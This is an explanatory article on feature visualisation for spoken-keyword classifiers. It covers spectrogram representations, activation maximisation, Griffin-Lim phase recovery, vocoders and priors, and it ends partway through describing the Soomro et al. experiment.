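# Feature visualisation for audio models: what it means for a network to "hear" a keyword, and how this differs from image visualisation

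## Spoken keywords, the networks that detect them, and feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding the input that a neural network, or a single unit inside it, responds to most strongly. Researchers developed them on networks that classify photographs, where the result is a picture anyone can look at. The same methods can also be applied to networks that recognise spoken words, where the result is a sound, or at least an array of numbers in the format the network takes in place of sound.

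Most of the audio networks covered here do keyword spotting, which means detecting one word, or a few fixed words, in audio. A familiar example is detecting the wake word that activates a voice assistant. *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues, 2025) gives "Alexa", "Hey Google" and "Hey Siri" as examples. The wake-word detector runs on the device itself, and heavier speech recognition starts on a server only after the wake word. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) explains that a detector on a server would need every device to send audio all the time, which would be very expensive and pose some risk to privacy. Because it runs on the device, a keyword spotter has to be small. Nearly all the audio it receives is silence, background noise or talk meant for somebody else, so its main task is to avoid responding when the keyword is absent.

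### From air pressure to a spectrogram

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, and the resulting list of numbers is the waveform. Keyword-spotting research commonly uses 16,000 samples per second, so one second of speech is a list of 16,000 numbers. A plot of the waveform shows where the speaker was loud and where they paused, but very little about which word they said.

Frequencies are more informative. To get them, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and applies a Fourier transform to each one, which expresses the samples as a sum of pure tones and gives the strength of each tone. The results for successive windows, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, an array with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Each cell holds the energy at that frequency in that slice of time. The transform also gives the phase of each tone, its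 position within its cycle, but an ordinary spectrogram leaves this out. The sampling rate limits how high the frequencies can go. RStudio's *Audio classification with Keras* (2019) shows that a recording made at 16,000 samples per second contains no frequencies above 8,000 hertz.

Human hearing separates low pitches more finely than high ones, and a mel spectrogram imitates this by pooling frequencies into bands that widen as frequency rises. *Understanding Audio Features via Trainable Basis Functions* (Heung, Cheuk and Herremans, 2022) uses a typical set-up, with 30-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds and 40 overlapping triangular bands between 0 and 8,000 hertz in place of about 240 separate frequencies. Most systems then take the logarithm of the energy in each band, which gives a log-mel spectrogram.

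A word's appearance in such an array depends on how the mouth makes it. Linguists divide words into phonemes, the smallest units of speech sound that distinguish one word from another. "Tree" and "three" differ only in their first phoneme. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how speakers produce the two consonants. For the "t", the tongue blocks the air completely and then releases it suddenly. For the "th", the tongue sits against the teeth and air escapes around it with a hiss. In a spectrogram, the "t" is a short gap followed by a burst, while the "th" is a stretch of weak noise. The rest of the two words is nearly identical.

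Vowels appear in a spectrogram as horizontal bands of high energy called formants. The vocal folds vibrate at a rate that sets the pitch of the voice, and the throat and mouth act as a resonating tube that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Each formant is one of the tube's resonances. Formants move when the tongue and lips move, and their positions distinguish the vowel of "beet" from the vowel of "boot", whoever is speaking and at whatever pitch. In "yes", the formants glide from the "y" into the vowel, followed by the high-pitched hiss of the "s".

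A full spectrogram is a wasteful way to record formants. Aalto University's *The cepstrum, mel-cepstrum and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs)* points out that a handful of numbers could give their positions and strengths, and one more the pitch. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, are the traditional, more compact alternative. The program takes one time slice of a log-mel spectrogram, treats its values as a curve, and describes the curve as a sum of cosine waves of increasing fineness (a discrete cosine transform). The early coefficients record the curve's broad shape, which includes the formants, and the later ones record fine ripple. MFCCs are harder to read than a spectrogram. Aalto University's *Cepstrum and MFCC* notes that in the closely related cepstrum, the position of a formant is spread over several coefficients, so it can't be read directly from any one of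 them.

### One second of audio through a keyword spotter

A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software library, builds a keyword spotter small enough to follow number by number. It distinguishes the eight words "down", "go", "left", "no", "right", "stop", "up" and "yes". The input is one second of audio, or 16,000 samples. The tutorial converts this into a spectrogram of 124 time slices by 129 frequencies, using windows of 255 samples that start every 128 samples. The network then shrinks the spectrogram to 32 by 32.

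Two convolutional layers follow. Each holds a set of filters, which here are three-by-three grids of weights. Each filter slides over the array, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The output is a map of where a small pattern occurs, such as a sudden onset of energy or a band that slopes upwards. The first layer has 32 filters. The second has 64 and works on the maps from the first, so its units respond to combinations of patterns over a larger patch. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each block of four, which leaves 12,544 numbers. Two ordinary layers, in which every unit connects to every number before it, reduce these to 128 and then to eight class scores, one per word.

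For a recording of somebody saying "no", the score for "no" is 4.26. "Go" comes next with 2.53, then "down" with 1.10, and the other five words have negative scores. A formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of word $i$. It gives "no" about 82%, "go" about 14% and "down" about 3%. The runner-up makes sense phonetically, since "no" and "go" have the same vowel. This network labels about 83% of its test recordings correctly, which is good enough for a tutorial and poor for a product.

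Most of the accuracy in designs of this kind comes from the convolutional layers. When Heung and colleagues applied a single layer of weighted sums to a mel spectrogram, with twelve possible answers, it was right 36.2% of the time; a deep convolutional network on the same input passed 90%. People say a word early or late in the second, fast or slowly, in high voices and low ones, and no fixed weighting of the spectrogram's cells can handle all that variation. Tang and Lin (2017), in *Deep Residual Learning for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, stacked enough convolutional layers for a unit near the output to draw on the whole second. Their input was 40 MFCCs per time slice. The best of their networks had 238,000 adjustable weights, and the smallest had 19,900.

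A keyword-spotting device receives a continuous stream of audio with nothing to mark where words begin. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The network runs repeatedly on overlapping stretches of audio, a moving average smooths the probabilities, and the device responds when the smoothed value for the keyword passes a threshold. It then briefly ignores further detections, because the next stretch contains part of the same word. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, in which the device responds to something other than the keyword, while a higher one produces more false rejects, in which it misses a spoken keyword.

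### The Speech Commands dataset

Much of the research on keyword spotting uses Google's Speech Commands, a collection of recorded words. Version 0.02, which Warden described in 2018, contains 105,829 utterances of 35 words by 2,618 speakers, each at most one second long. The words include the digits, commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left", and extra words that a detector should learn to ignore. Warden chose some of the extra words because they sound like a target word, as "tree" sounds like "three". The collection has 1,759 recordings of "tree" and 3,727 of "three".

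Volunteers recorded themselves through a web page, on their own phones and laptops, with whatever noise was around. Warden then had a paid worker listen to each clip and type the word, and he removed the clips where the typed word did not match the label. Each label left in the dataset was therefore confirmed by only one listener.

The standard test has twelve answers: ten command words, "unknown word" and "silence". The network that came with the dataset scored 88.2% on it in 2018, and results have since come close to 100%. Park, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Masking to Merging*, report 98.13% on the harder task of telling all 35 words apart. Their network is a transformer with 87 million weights that cuts the spectrogram into square patches, and they started its training from a network trained to classify photographs. Networks small enough for a cheap chip do somewhat worse. The 14,400-weight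 spotter of Bartoli and colleagues reaches an F1 score of 92.4% on ten words. F1 penalises both misses and false detections.

A few designs skip the spectrogram. *Tartar* (Bezaitis, Själander and colleagues, 2026) feeds the raw waveform to a small network and gets 95.93% on the twelve-answer test. It does this to save time and power, since computing MFCCs can use as much of either as the network itself. The network still separates sound by frequency, because each filter in the first layer passes one band of frequencies, and training sets where the band begins and ends.

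All these percentages are for short clips of single words. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) calls that task word classification and reserves "keyword spotting" for detecting a word in running audio just after it is spoken. Accuracy can be much lower on running audio. Warden's network, which scored 88.2% on clips, found 49% of the words in a ten-minute stream and labelled 46% correctly.

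### Activation maximisation

A high score on a test set doesn't show what in the recordings the network responds to. One way to find out is to run many recordings through the network and collect those that most strongly activate a chosen unit, called its maximally activating examples. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists the drawbacks of this method for images. The search is slow, the collection may lack the most informative input, and many examples are hard to summarise in one description. Each example also contains irrelevant details, so if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch. Speech has the same problem, because a clip of "yes" also reflects a particular voice, accent, room and microphone.

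The alternative is to construct the input. Activation maximisation treats the question as an optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit, and $x^*$ is the input for which that activation is highest. No formula gives $x^*$ directly, so the program climbs towards it. It starts from random noise and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

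The fraction is the gradient. For each cell of the input, it gives the rate at which the activation would rise if the value in that cell increased slightly. The program moves all the cells a small step, of size $\epsilon$, in the direction that increases the activation, then computes the gradient again. Activation maximisation uses the same calculus as training, but it adjusts the input and holds the weights fixed instead of the other way round. The process may stop at a local maximum, and a different starting input may lead to a different one.

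The formulas apply to audio as well as pictures. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2019) gives the same two formulas for a network trained on Speech Commands. For the TensorFlow spotter above, $x$ would be the 124-by-129 spectrogram, which has nearly 16,000 adjustable numbers, and $a(x)$ could be the score for "no".

The quantity $a$ can be either the score or the softmax probability. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use the score, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. However, Nguyen and colleagues mention that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" score also tends to raise the score for "impala", a similar antelope, so the result may not show what distinguishes the target. The same could happen in sound with "tree"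 and "three".

With images, the bare procedure often produces results that no person can interpret. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for "bell pepper" that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks to a person like coloured static. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet enough to change the network's classification. In a well-known case, a network labels a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after such a change. Climbing the gradient can produce both kinds of image, starting from noise for the first and from a real photograph for the second.

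Researchers get legible pictures by adding a prior, a constraint that keeps the image close to natural ones. Zhu and Cangelosi did this for four image classifiers (three convolutional networks and one transformer), with 1,000 steps per picture. All four gave red-and-black spotted patterns for the class "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "monarch butterfly". A feature visualisation succeeds when somebody who knows nothing about the network can name the class from the picture and see colours and textures that the network responds to.

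Even a picture like that leaves doubt about what the network has learned. One of the four networks, MobileNet, filled its images with many small copies of the insect. Nguyen and colleagues discuss images with pieces of bell pepper scattered about, and ask whether the network learned the shape of a whole pepper or only the shiny green skin. A viewer can recognise the pepper in these images whichever of the two the network learned.

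### Four things that "hearing" a keyword could mean

When a person hears the word "yes", several things are true at once, and we don't usually need to distinguish them. In a network, some can be true without the others, so the claim that a network "hears the keyword" could mean any of the following.

1. It gives the right label when somebody says the word. Accuracy on recordings measures this, and a network could achieve it by any route at all, including an accident of how the volunteers made their recordings.

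2. The sound that excites it most is the word. This is the claim that activation maximisation tests, and the ladybird pictures are its counterpart in vision. A network could label every recording of "yes" correctly and still respond more strongly to some noise that no mouth could produce.

3. It relies on the phonetic cues by which people tell the word. For "tree" against "three", that would mean the burst or the hiss at the start. A network that went by the length of the vowel instead might do well on a test set, and it would be using something that listeners hardly attend to.

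4. The sounds it treats as that word are ones that people also take for that word. This concerns the whole range of sounds that the network accepts, including those that nobody recorded for the test set. It fails if the network accepts a sound in which people hear a different word, or no word.

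## Why a spectrogram is not a picture

Activation maximisation on an image classifier produces an array of pixel values, which a screen can always display as a picture, even if it looks like static. On a keyword spotter, the same procedure usually produces a spectrogram, and a spectrogram built cell by cell may not match any sound. Even one that does is hard to judge by eye. Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2015) noted in *Auralisation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that looking at a spectrogram gives less intuition than looking at an image, and they converted their results to audio so they could listen to them.

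### Time and frequency are different kinds of axis

Both axes of a photograph measure distance. A bird that moves from the bottom of the frame to the top is still the same bird, and convolutional networks use this by applying the same filter weights at every position. In a spectrogram, moving a pattern to the right only makes the sound happen later, but moving it up raises its frequencies and makes it a different sound.

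When somebody speaks at a pitch of 100 hertz, the energy of the voice lies at 100 hertz and its whole-number multiples (200, 300, 400 and so on), which are called harmonics. Shifting this pattern up by 50 hertz gives 150, 250, 350 and 450. A voice at a pitch of 150 hertz has harmonics at 150, 300, 450 and 600, so the shifted pattern isn't a higher version of the same voice. *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (Huzaifah and Wyse, 2019) explains that raising the pitch moves the harmonics apart as well as up, and that a plain shift changes the timbre, the quality that distinguishes two instruments playing the same note.

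A logarithmic frequency axis fixes this part of the problem, because doubling a frequency then moves it by the same distance wherever it starts. The mel scale does so only partly. A common formula for it is

$$f_{\text{mel}} = 2595 \,\log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

with $f$ in hertz. Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, and going from 400 to 800 hertz covers about 350. The harmonics of a low voice and a high one therefore form different patterns on a mel spectrogram too.

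For speech, no frequency scale makes a vertical shift of the spectrogram equivalent to a change in pitch. When a speaker raises their pitch, the harmonics move up but the formants stay roughly where they are, whereas a vertical shift moves both. The vowels of "beet" and "boot" have similar first formants, but the second is much higher in "beet", so lowering it brings the vowel closer to that of "boot".

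Other edits that are harmless in a photograph also change the sound a spectrogram represents. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* that enlarging an object in a picture only makes it look closer, whereas enlarging a pattern in a spectrogram makes the sound last longer and stretches its range of frequencies. Rotating a spectrogram by 90 degrees turns a steady tone (a horizontal line) into a click (a vertical line). Flipping a spectrogram of speech left to right gives the speech played backwards.

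### One voice in many cells, and many sounds in one

Objects in photographs mostly occupy connected patches, but a voice in a spectrogram is spread across separate ridges, one for each harmonic. A voice with a pitch of 120 hertz has 66 harmonics below 8,000 hertz, with little energy between them. If the spectrogram's cells are 31.25 hertz apart, a typical spacing, neighbouring ridges are nearly four cells apart. A three-by-three filter in the first layer therefore covers one ridge at most, and only later layers can combine ridges from the same voice.

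Keyword spotters with mel input have less of this problem. With 40 bands between 0 and 8,000 hertz, neighbouring bands are about 44 hertz apart at the bottom of the range and about 500 hertz apart at the top. Above roughly 1,250 hertz, the bands are farther apart than the harmonics of a 120-hertz voice, so the ridges merge and leave mainly the broad shape of the formants. This helps a network that must recognise words from any speaker, but a mel spectrogram therefore holds little of the fine structure that a listener would need to hear a natural voice.

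Sounds also combine differently from objects. In a photograph the nearer object hides the one behind it, and a pixel nearly always belongs to one of them. Wyse (2017), in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls sounds "transparent", because several can have energy at the same frequency at the same moment. Their air pressures add up. For two tones of the same frequency with magnitudes $|A|$ and $|B|$, the magnitude of the sum is given by

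$$|A+B|^2 = |A|^2 + |B|^2 + 2\,|A|\,|B|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the difference between their phases. Two equal tones in phase double the pressure, which is a gain of 6 decibels. In opposite phase they cancel, and the cell shows silence. A quarter of a cycle apart, they gain 3 decibels. The spectrogram contains no phases, so nobody can calculate the spectrogram of a mixture exactly from the spectrograms of its parts.

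On a logarithmic scale, adding two sounds looks more like the louder one hiding the quieter one. If one tone is 20 decibels weaker than the other, adding it changes the level of a spectrogram cell by less than 1 decibel in either direction, so the louder tone almost entirely determines the level. But the louder sound can differ from cell to cell, so when two people talk at once, cells that belong mainly to one voice are interleaved with cells that belong mainly to the other.

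### Why image networks work on spectrograms all the same

Even so, people routinely feed spectrograms to networks designed for photographs, with good results. Macaulay Library's *From sound to images part 1* (2021) describes a bird-sound identifier that gives spectrograms to a standard computer-vision model. Park and colleagues' highly accurate keyword network also started out as a photograph classifier. Spectrograms can also help with interpretation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that maps of the influential parts of an input were more informative on spectrograms of spoken digits than on waveforms.

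A classifier can start with wrong assumptions about its input if it has enough labelled examples to correct them. In TensorFlow's tutorial spotter, the convolutional filters apply the same weights at 300 hertz and at 3,000 hertz. But the next layer has a separate connection to each position, so training can give a low-frequency response a different meaning from a high-frequency one. Some designs avoid the wrong assumption from the start. Huzaifah and Wyse recommend one that treats frequencies the way an image network treats red, green and blue, with each filter spanning all frequencies at once and sliding only along time.

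Treating a spectrogram as a picture causes much more trouble in synthesis than in classification. Wyse tried style transfer, a relative of activation maximisation that adjusts an input until its activations match the content of one example and the texture of another. With VGG-19, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, the spectrograms combined in visually interesting ways, but the sounds were far less convincing than the pictures the method makes from photographs. A small network trained on 2,000 environmental sounds did not introduce the same audible artefacts. Huzaifah and Wyse got a similar result with two-dimensional filters: the patterns in the spectrogram resembled those of image style transfer but made little sense as sound. An image architecture's high accuracy on recordings is therefore poor evidence that an input optimised through it will sound like anything.

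### Arrays that match no sound

A count of the numbers involved shows how easily an optimised spectrogram can fail to match a sound. Take one second of audio, or 16,000 samples. Cut it into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) that start every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), and 98 windows fit. A program usually pads each window with zeros to 512 values, a convenient length for the Fourier transform, and gets 257 magnitudes between 0 and 8,000 hertz. The spectrogram then has

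$$98 \times 257 = 25{,}186$$

cells. Only 16,000 numbers can vary in the waveform, so the spectrograms of real sounds fill a thin surface inside the space of all arrays of that size. A point chosen at random in a room almost never lies on a particular sheet of paper, and for the same reason an array chosen at random is almost never the spectrogram of a sound.

Most arrays are not the spectrogram of any sound, because neighbouring windows overlap. For example, no sound can produce an array in which the 51st column is full of energy while the columns before and after it are empty. Counting samples from zero, the 51st window covers samples 8,000 to 8,399, the window before it covers 7,840 to 8,239, and the one after it covers 8,160 to 8,559. The two neighbours together contain every sample of the middle window. If their columns are empty, all those samples are zero, so the middle column must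 be empty too. The pixels of a photograph have no such restriction, so a photograph can show a single bright column on a black background.

Perraudin, Balazs and Søndergaard (2013), in *A Fast Griffin-Lim Algorithm*, call an array of magnitudes valid if some signal has exactly those magnitudes. Engineers use the related term "consistent" for a complex spectrogram, one with a phase as well as a magnitude in each cell. The definition in *DiffPhase* (2022) is

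$$\mathbf{S} = \mathrm{STFT}(\mathrm{iSTFT}(\mathbf{S}))$$

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) produces a spectrogram from overlapping windows of a waveform, and its inverse (iSTFT) turns a spectrogram back into a waveform. A spectrogram is consistent if converting it to a waveform and back leaves it unchanged. An inconsistent spectrogram comes back different, because its overlapping windows give different values for the samples they share and the iSTFT averages them. Changing only the phase can even turn speech into silence. If we split a speech recording into rectangular windows that overlap by half and reverse the sign of every second window, the magnitudes stay the same, but each sample now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two copies cancel in the iSTFT.

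Pooling to 40 mel bands leaves $98 \times 40 = 3{,}920$ numbers, far fewer than the 16,000 in the waveform, so many waveforms share one mel spectrogram. They differ in their phases and in how the energy is distributed within each band. Some mel arrays still match no waveform. The full column between two empty ones is just as impossible after pooling, and the overlap in frequency between neighbouring bands rules out other arrays. An optimised mel spectrogram can therefore match many different sounds or none.

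These facts matter for the claim that a network's keyword is the sound that activates it most strongly. Gradient steps adjust each cell of a spectrogram separately, and nothing keeps the cells compatible with one another. The network was trained only on spectrograms of real recordings, so its responses to arrays that no sound could produce are a by-product of that training. If the result looks like noise, the network may have learned an unusual representation of "yes", or the search may have reached an array that doesn't correspond to any sound.

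### From a spectrogram back to sound: Griffin-Lim

Listening to an optimised spectrogram requires supplying the missing phases. The classic method is the Griffin-Lim algorithm of 1984, which works as follows.

1. Give every cell a guessed phase, often a random one.
2. Convert each column into a short piece of waveform with the inverse transform, and combine the overlapping pieces into a single waveform.
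3. Compute the complex spectrogram of this waveform. It is consistent, but its magnitudes have drifted away from the desired ones.
4. Keep the new phases, restore the desired magnitudes, and go back to step 2.

Perraudin and colleagues write one round as

$$c_n = P_{C_1}\big(P_{C_2}(c_{n-1})\big)$$

where $c_n$ is the complex spectrogram after round $n$. The operation $P_{C_2}$ restores the desired magnitudes, and $P_{C_1}$ replaces the result with the nearest consistent spectrogram. The method works because neighbouring windows share samples, 240 out of 400 in the example above. The magnitudes of one column thus carry some information about the phases of the next, and combining the pieces weakens whatever the columns disagree on.

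With a valid spectrogram and plenty of overlap, the results are often good. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* describes the quality of a speech recording after 32 rounds as good overall, with easily heard distortion. In the same page's test of two pure tones, the algorithm recovers the higher one reasonably well but gets stuck on the lower one. According to *STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015), the error never rises from one round to the next, but there is no known guarantee that the method finds the right waveform. In *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012), even the best of ten random starts sometimes ended at a poor solution, especially when the windows were far apart.

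Those tests mostly start from the spectrogram of a real sound. An optimised spectrogram is a harder case, closer to an experiment in which Perraudin and colleagues multiplied the cells of a spectrogram by random numbers. Usually no signal fits such an array exactly, so the algorithm can only look for one that comes close. The resulting waveform then has a different spectrogram from the one the network scored. A researcher who plays the sound to listeners should first put it back through the network, because it may not score as highly as the original array.

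A mel spectrogram requires an extra step because its 40 band energies have to be converted into 257 magnitudes before or during the search for phases. *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency of Full-band Magnitude* (2023) presents a method that recovers both the magnitudes and the phases. Any method has to divide the energy within each band, and the network's score can't be used to choose between divisions that yield the same 40 values, because they all get the same score.

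### Neural vocoders

Griffin-Lim uses only the requirement of consistency. *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019) points out that the algorithm ignores what kind of signal it is reconstructing, and that prior knowledge about the signal can improve the quality. A neural vocoder is a network that gets this knowledge from many recordings, by learning to produce a waveform from a spectrogram or a similar description of speech.

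WaveNet, an early and well-known example, predicts the waveform one sample at a time from the samples before it, and extra input such as the current phoneme steers the prediction. Wyse wrote in 2017 that this took many minutes of processing per second of audio. Other methods produce the phases rather than the samples. *DiffPhase* does this with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates data by removing noise in steps.

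A good vocoder makes better-sounding speech than Griffin-Lim, but it can mislead listeners when used for feature visualisation. Griffin-Lim adds phases and a metallic distortion, which a listener can recognise as a fault of the reconstruction. A vocoder trained on speech can add a clear voice, a steady pitch and natural transitions between phonemes. If its input is an array that only vaguely resembles "yes", the output may be much closer to a spoken "yes" than the array was. A listener who recognises the word is then responding partly to what the vocoder learned in training. Researchers could check for this by giving the vocoder arrays optimised on a network with random weights and measuring how often people hear words in the output. This caution applies to the keyword experiment of Soomro and colleagues, who used WaveNet to make their results audible.

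Synthetic speech can also differ from real speech in ways that a network can learn to detect. Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, generated 13,000 utterances with each of two text-to-speech systems, both of which ended in a vocoder called HiFi-GAN. They trained a separate classifier for each system to distinguish its output from real recordings, and both classifiers were right almost every time. The experiment doesn't separate the traces left by the vocoder from those left by the rest of the system.

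### Optimising the waveform instead

Phase recovery becomes unnecessary if the program optimises the waveform itself. The steps from waveform to log-mel spectrogram are a Fourier transform, a magnitude, a weighted sum and a logarithm, and all of them have derivatives, apart from awkward points at zero that a small added constant takes care of. By the chain rule, the gradient passes through the spectrogram $S$ to the waveform $w$:

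$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial w} = \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial a}{\partial S}$$

Heung and colleagues built the Fourier transform and the mel bands into their keyword spotter as its first layer, so that training could adjust them. Activation maximisation can use the same kind of front end with its weights fixed. In *Audio Deepdream*, Resnick and Ardila (2016) instead studied a network that takes raw audio. In *Time Domain Neural Audio Style Transfer*, Mital (2017) optimised waveforms directly to avoid phase reconstruction.

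The main advantage of optimising the waveform is that every intermediate result is a sound. Its spectrogram is valid by construction, anyone can play it without a vocoder, and the network's score is for the same sound that people hear. Waveform optimisation is therefore the better test of whether the network's highest-scoring sound is the keyword, whereas spectrogram optimisation finds the highest-scoring array. Every sound has a spectrogram among the possible arrays, so the best array scores at least as high as the best sound. A large gap between the two scores would mean that the network responds most strongly to arrays that no sound could produce. In practice neither search is sure to find its true maximum, so the gap is only an estimate.

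A result can be a sound and still be only hiss or an adversarial example. Optimising a waveform can also leave unwanted noise when the network's input is a mel spectrogram. At any point, to a first approximation, the network's response depends on at most 3,920 combinations of the 16,000 samples, so each gradient step leaves at least 12,080 independent directions unchanged. If the search starts from noise, much of that noise can remain audible in the final sound because removing it would not raise the score. Optimising a spectrogram avoids this leftover noise, but Griffin-Lim or a vocoder must then supply the information that the spectrogram lacks.

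Researchers working with waveforms have sometimes plotted the results instead of listening to them. *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017) describes gradient ascent on snippets of 729 samples and displays the results as spectra, sorted by strongest frequency. The filters followed a roughly logarithmic frequency scale, similar to the mel scale. Such a plot may be enough for a unit in an early layer, but it wouldn't help much in determining whether a unit responds to "yes", because that depends on how the frequencies change over time.

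### Which image priors make sense for sound

The priors that make optimised images legible take a few standard forms. Nguyen and colleagues write the usual one as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $R(x)$ is large for inputs that look unnatural. Other priors change the input at each step or restrict the search to a smaller set of inputs. These methods are still in use: *SALVE* (2025) combines a penalty on large pixel values, a smoothness penalty and random transformations. Each of them contains an assumption about pictures, and some of the assumptions fail for sound.

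Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so only patterns that work in several positions survive. Shifts in time suit keyword spotting well because people begin the word at different moments. Shifts in frequency are safe only when small. A slight upward shift sounds like a speaker with a shorter vocal tract, such as a child, but a large one changes the vowel.

Scaling a spectrogram makes sense if the program treats the two axes separately. Stretching time by a few per cent imitates slower speech, and stretching frequency a little imitates a speaker with a different head size. Stretching both together, as with a photograph, ties speaking rate to head size for no reason. Rotation has no counterpart in speech because it mixes time with frequency.

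A related image technique is to optimise a small picture, enlarge it, and continue optimising. *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (2022) describes the same idea for waveforms, with five rounds of 100 steps and an input that grows by a factor of 1.8 each time. If the program enlarges a waveform by stretching it like a picture, and the playback rate stays the same, every frequency falls by the same factor, so a component at 1,800 hertz drops to 1,000. The next round starts from a sound with different formants, and much of the previous round's work may be lost.

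Limiting extreme values is less straightforward for a spectrogram than for a waveform, whose samples can naturally be kept between −1 and 1 because audio files have that limit. Huzaifah and Wyse found that clipping spectrogram cells to their allowed range left many stuck at the ends of that range and made the sound worse, although similar clipping works reasonably well for images. They switched to a penalty that grows as values leave the range. On a log spectrogram, a penalty that pulls values towards zero pulls them towards an arbitrary loudness instead of silence, which is a large negative number.

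Total variation, the usual smoothness penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It removes static from pictures, but in a spectrogram it also discourages sudden changes over time, such as the burst of the "t" that separates "tree" from "three". The bias is stronger on a waveform. At 16,000 samples per second, a tone at 5,000 hertz changes about 14 times as much from sample to sample as an equally strong tone at 300 hertz, so the penalty would suppress the "s" of "yes" well before it affected the vowel. A more suitable constraint for spectrograms is consistency, which forces neighbouring columns to agree only as much as they do in real sounds. *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction* (Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama, 2008) derives a measure of consistency that a program could use as a penalty.

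**Fourier parameterisation** adjusts the strengths of wave patterns that span the whole picture, instead of adjusting individual pixels. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, note that this reduces adversarial noise in images. The method carries over easily to waveforms, where the wave patterns are tones, and researchers have used it to synthesise sounds for the speech network wav2vec 2.0. A newer variant for images, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), fixes the magnitudes of the wave patterns and optimises only their phases. This suits photographs because their magnitudes are broadly similar and the phases determine where the edges are. A version for sound would fix how much of each frequency the one-second clip contains and optimise only the timing. But words differ in their overall mix of frequencies ("yes" has a hiss that "no"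 lacks), so fixing the magnitudes to an average over all speech would distort some keywords more than others.

**Learned priors.** The strongest constraint on images comes from a generator, a network trained to turn a short code into a realistic picture. Nguyen and colleagues describe one whose codes have 4,096 numbers. The program runs gradient ascent on the code, and the generator turns each code into something close to a photograph. Speech arguably needs such a prior more than images do, because hand-made rules about smoothness and size capture so little of what makes a sound speech. Soomro and colleagues used a learned decoder as the prior in their keyword experiment. The drawback is the same as with a vocoder: a generator that can produce only speech will return speech even when the network responds most strongly to a noise.

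## Synthesising a sound that a keyword classifier accepts

In 2019 Soomro and colleagues used activation maximisation to find out what a keyword classifier responds to. Their experiment appears to be the most direct published test of whether the sound that activates such a network most strongly is the keyword itself. They synthesised inputs for all 35 words of Speech Commands, with and without a prior learned from speech, and checked the results with a second network and with human listeners.

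### The classifier, the decoder and the vocoder

The network was a standard convolutional classifier that took mel spectrograms as input. After 50 passes through the training data, it labelled 82.75% of the test recordings correctly. This was low even then, because de Andrade, Leo and colleagues had already reached 93.9% on the same 35 words in *A neural attention model for speech command recognition* (2018).

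The design copies the picture-generator prior that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced for images. To get a comparable generator for speech, Soomro and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Speech Commands. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code (the encoder's job) and then rebuilds the input from the code (the decoder's job). They kept the decoder and put it in front of the classifier, so that the search became

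$$z^* = \arg\max_z \, a(G(z))$$

where $z$ is the code, $G$ is the decoder and $a$ is the classifier's activation for the chosen word.

To synthesise "left", the program draws a random code, the decoder turns it into a mel spectrogram $x$, and the classifier scores the spectrogram. The gradient then runs back through both networks to the code:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

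The last factor is the cell-by-cell gradient that a search without a prior would follow. Multiplying by the first factor keeps only the changes that adjusting the decoder's code can produce. A decoder trained on speech can rarely brighten a single cell on its own, so this removes most of the speckle that spoils results without a prior.

Their vocoder was a WaveNet that someone else had trained on LJSpeech, a collection of recordings of one woman reading aloud. They computed the classifier's spectrograms with the vocoder's code, so they could feed an optimised array straight into the vocoder.

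The noise-to-class runs started from random spectrogram values, or from a random code if the program used the decoder, and adjusted that starting point towards a chosen word. The class-to-class runs started from a real test recording and adjusted it further towards the word the speaker had said. When using the decoder, the program first encoded the recording and then adjusted its code.

### Agreement with a second classifier

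A high score from the classifier under study proves little, because the search follows that classifier's own gradients. Soomro and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to the same specification and used it to label the results. They ran 10,000 searches from random starts for each word and each method.

| | No prior | Decoder as prior |
|---|---|---|
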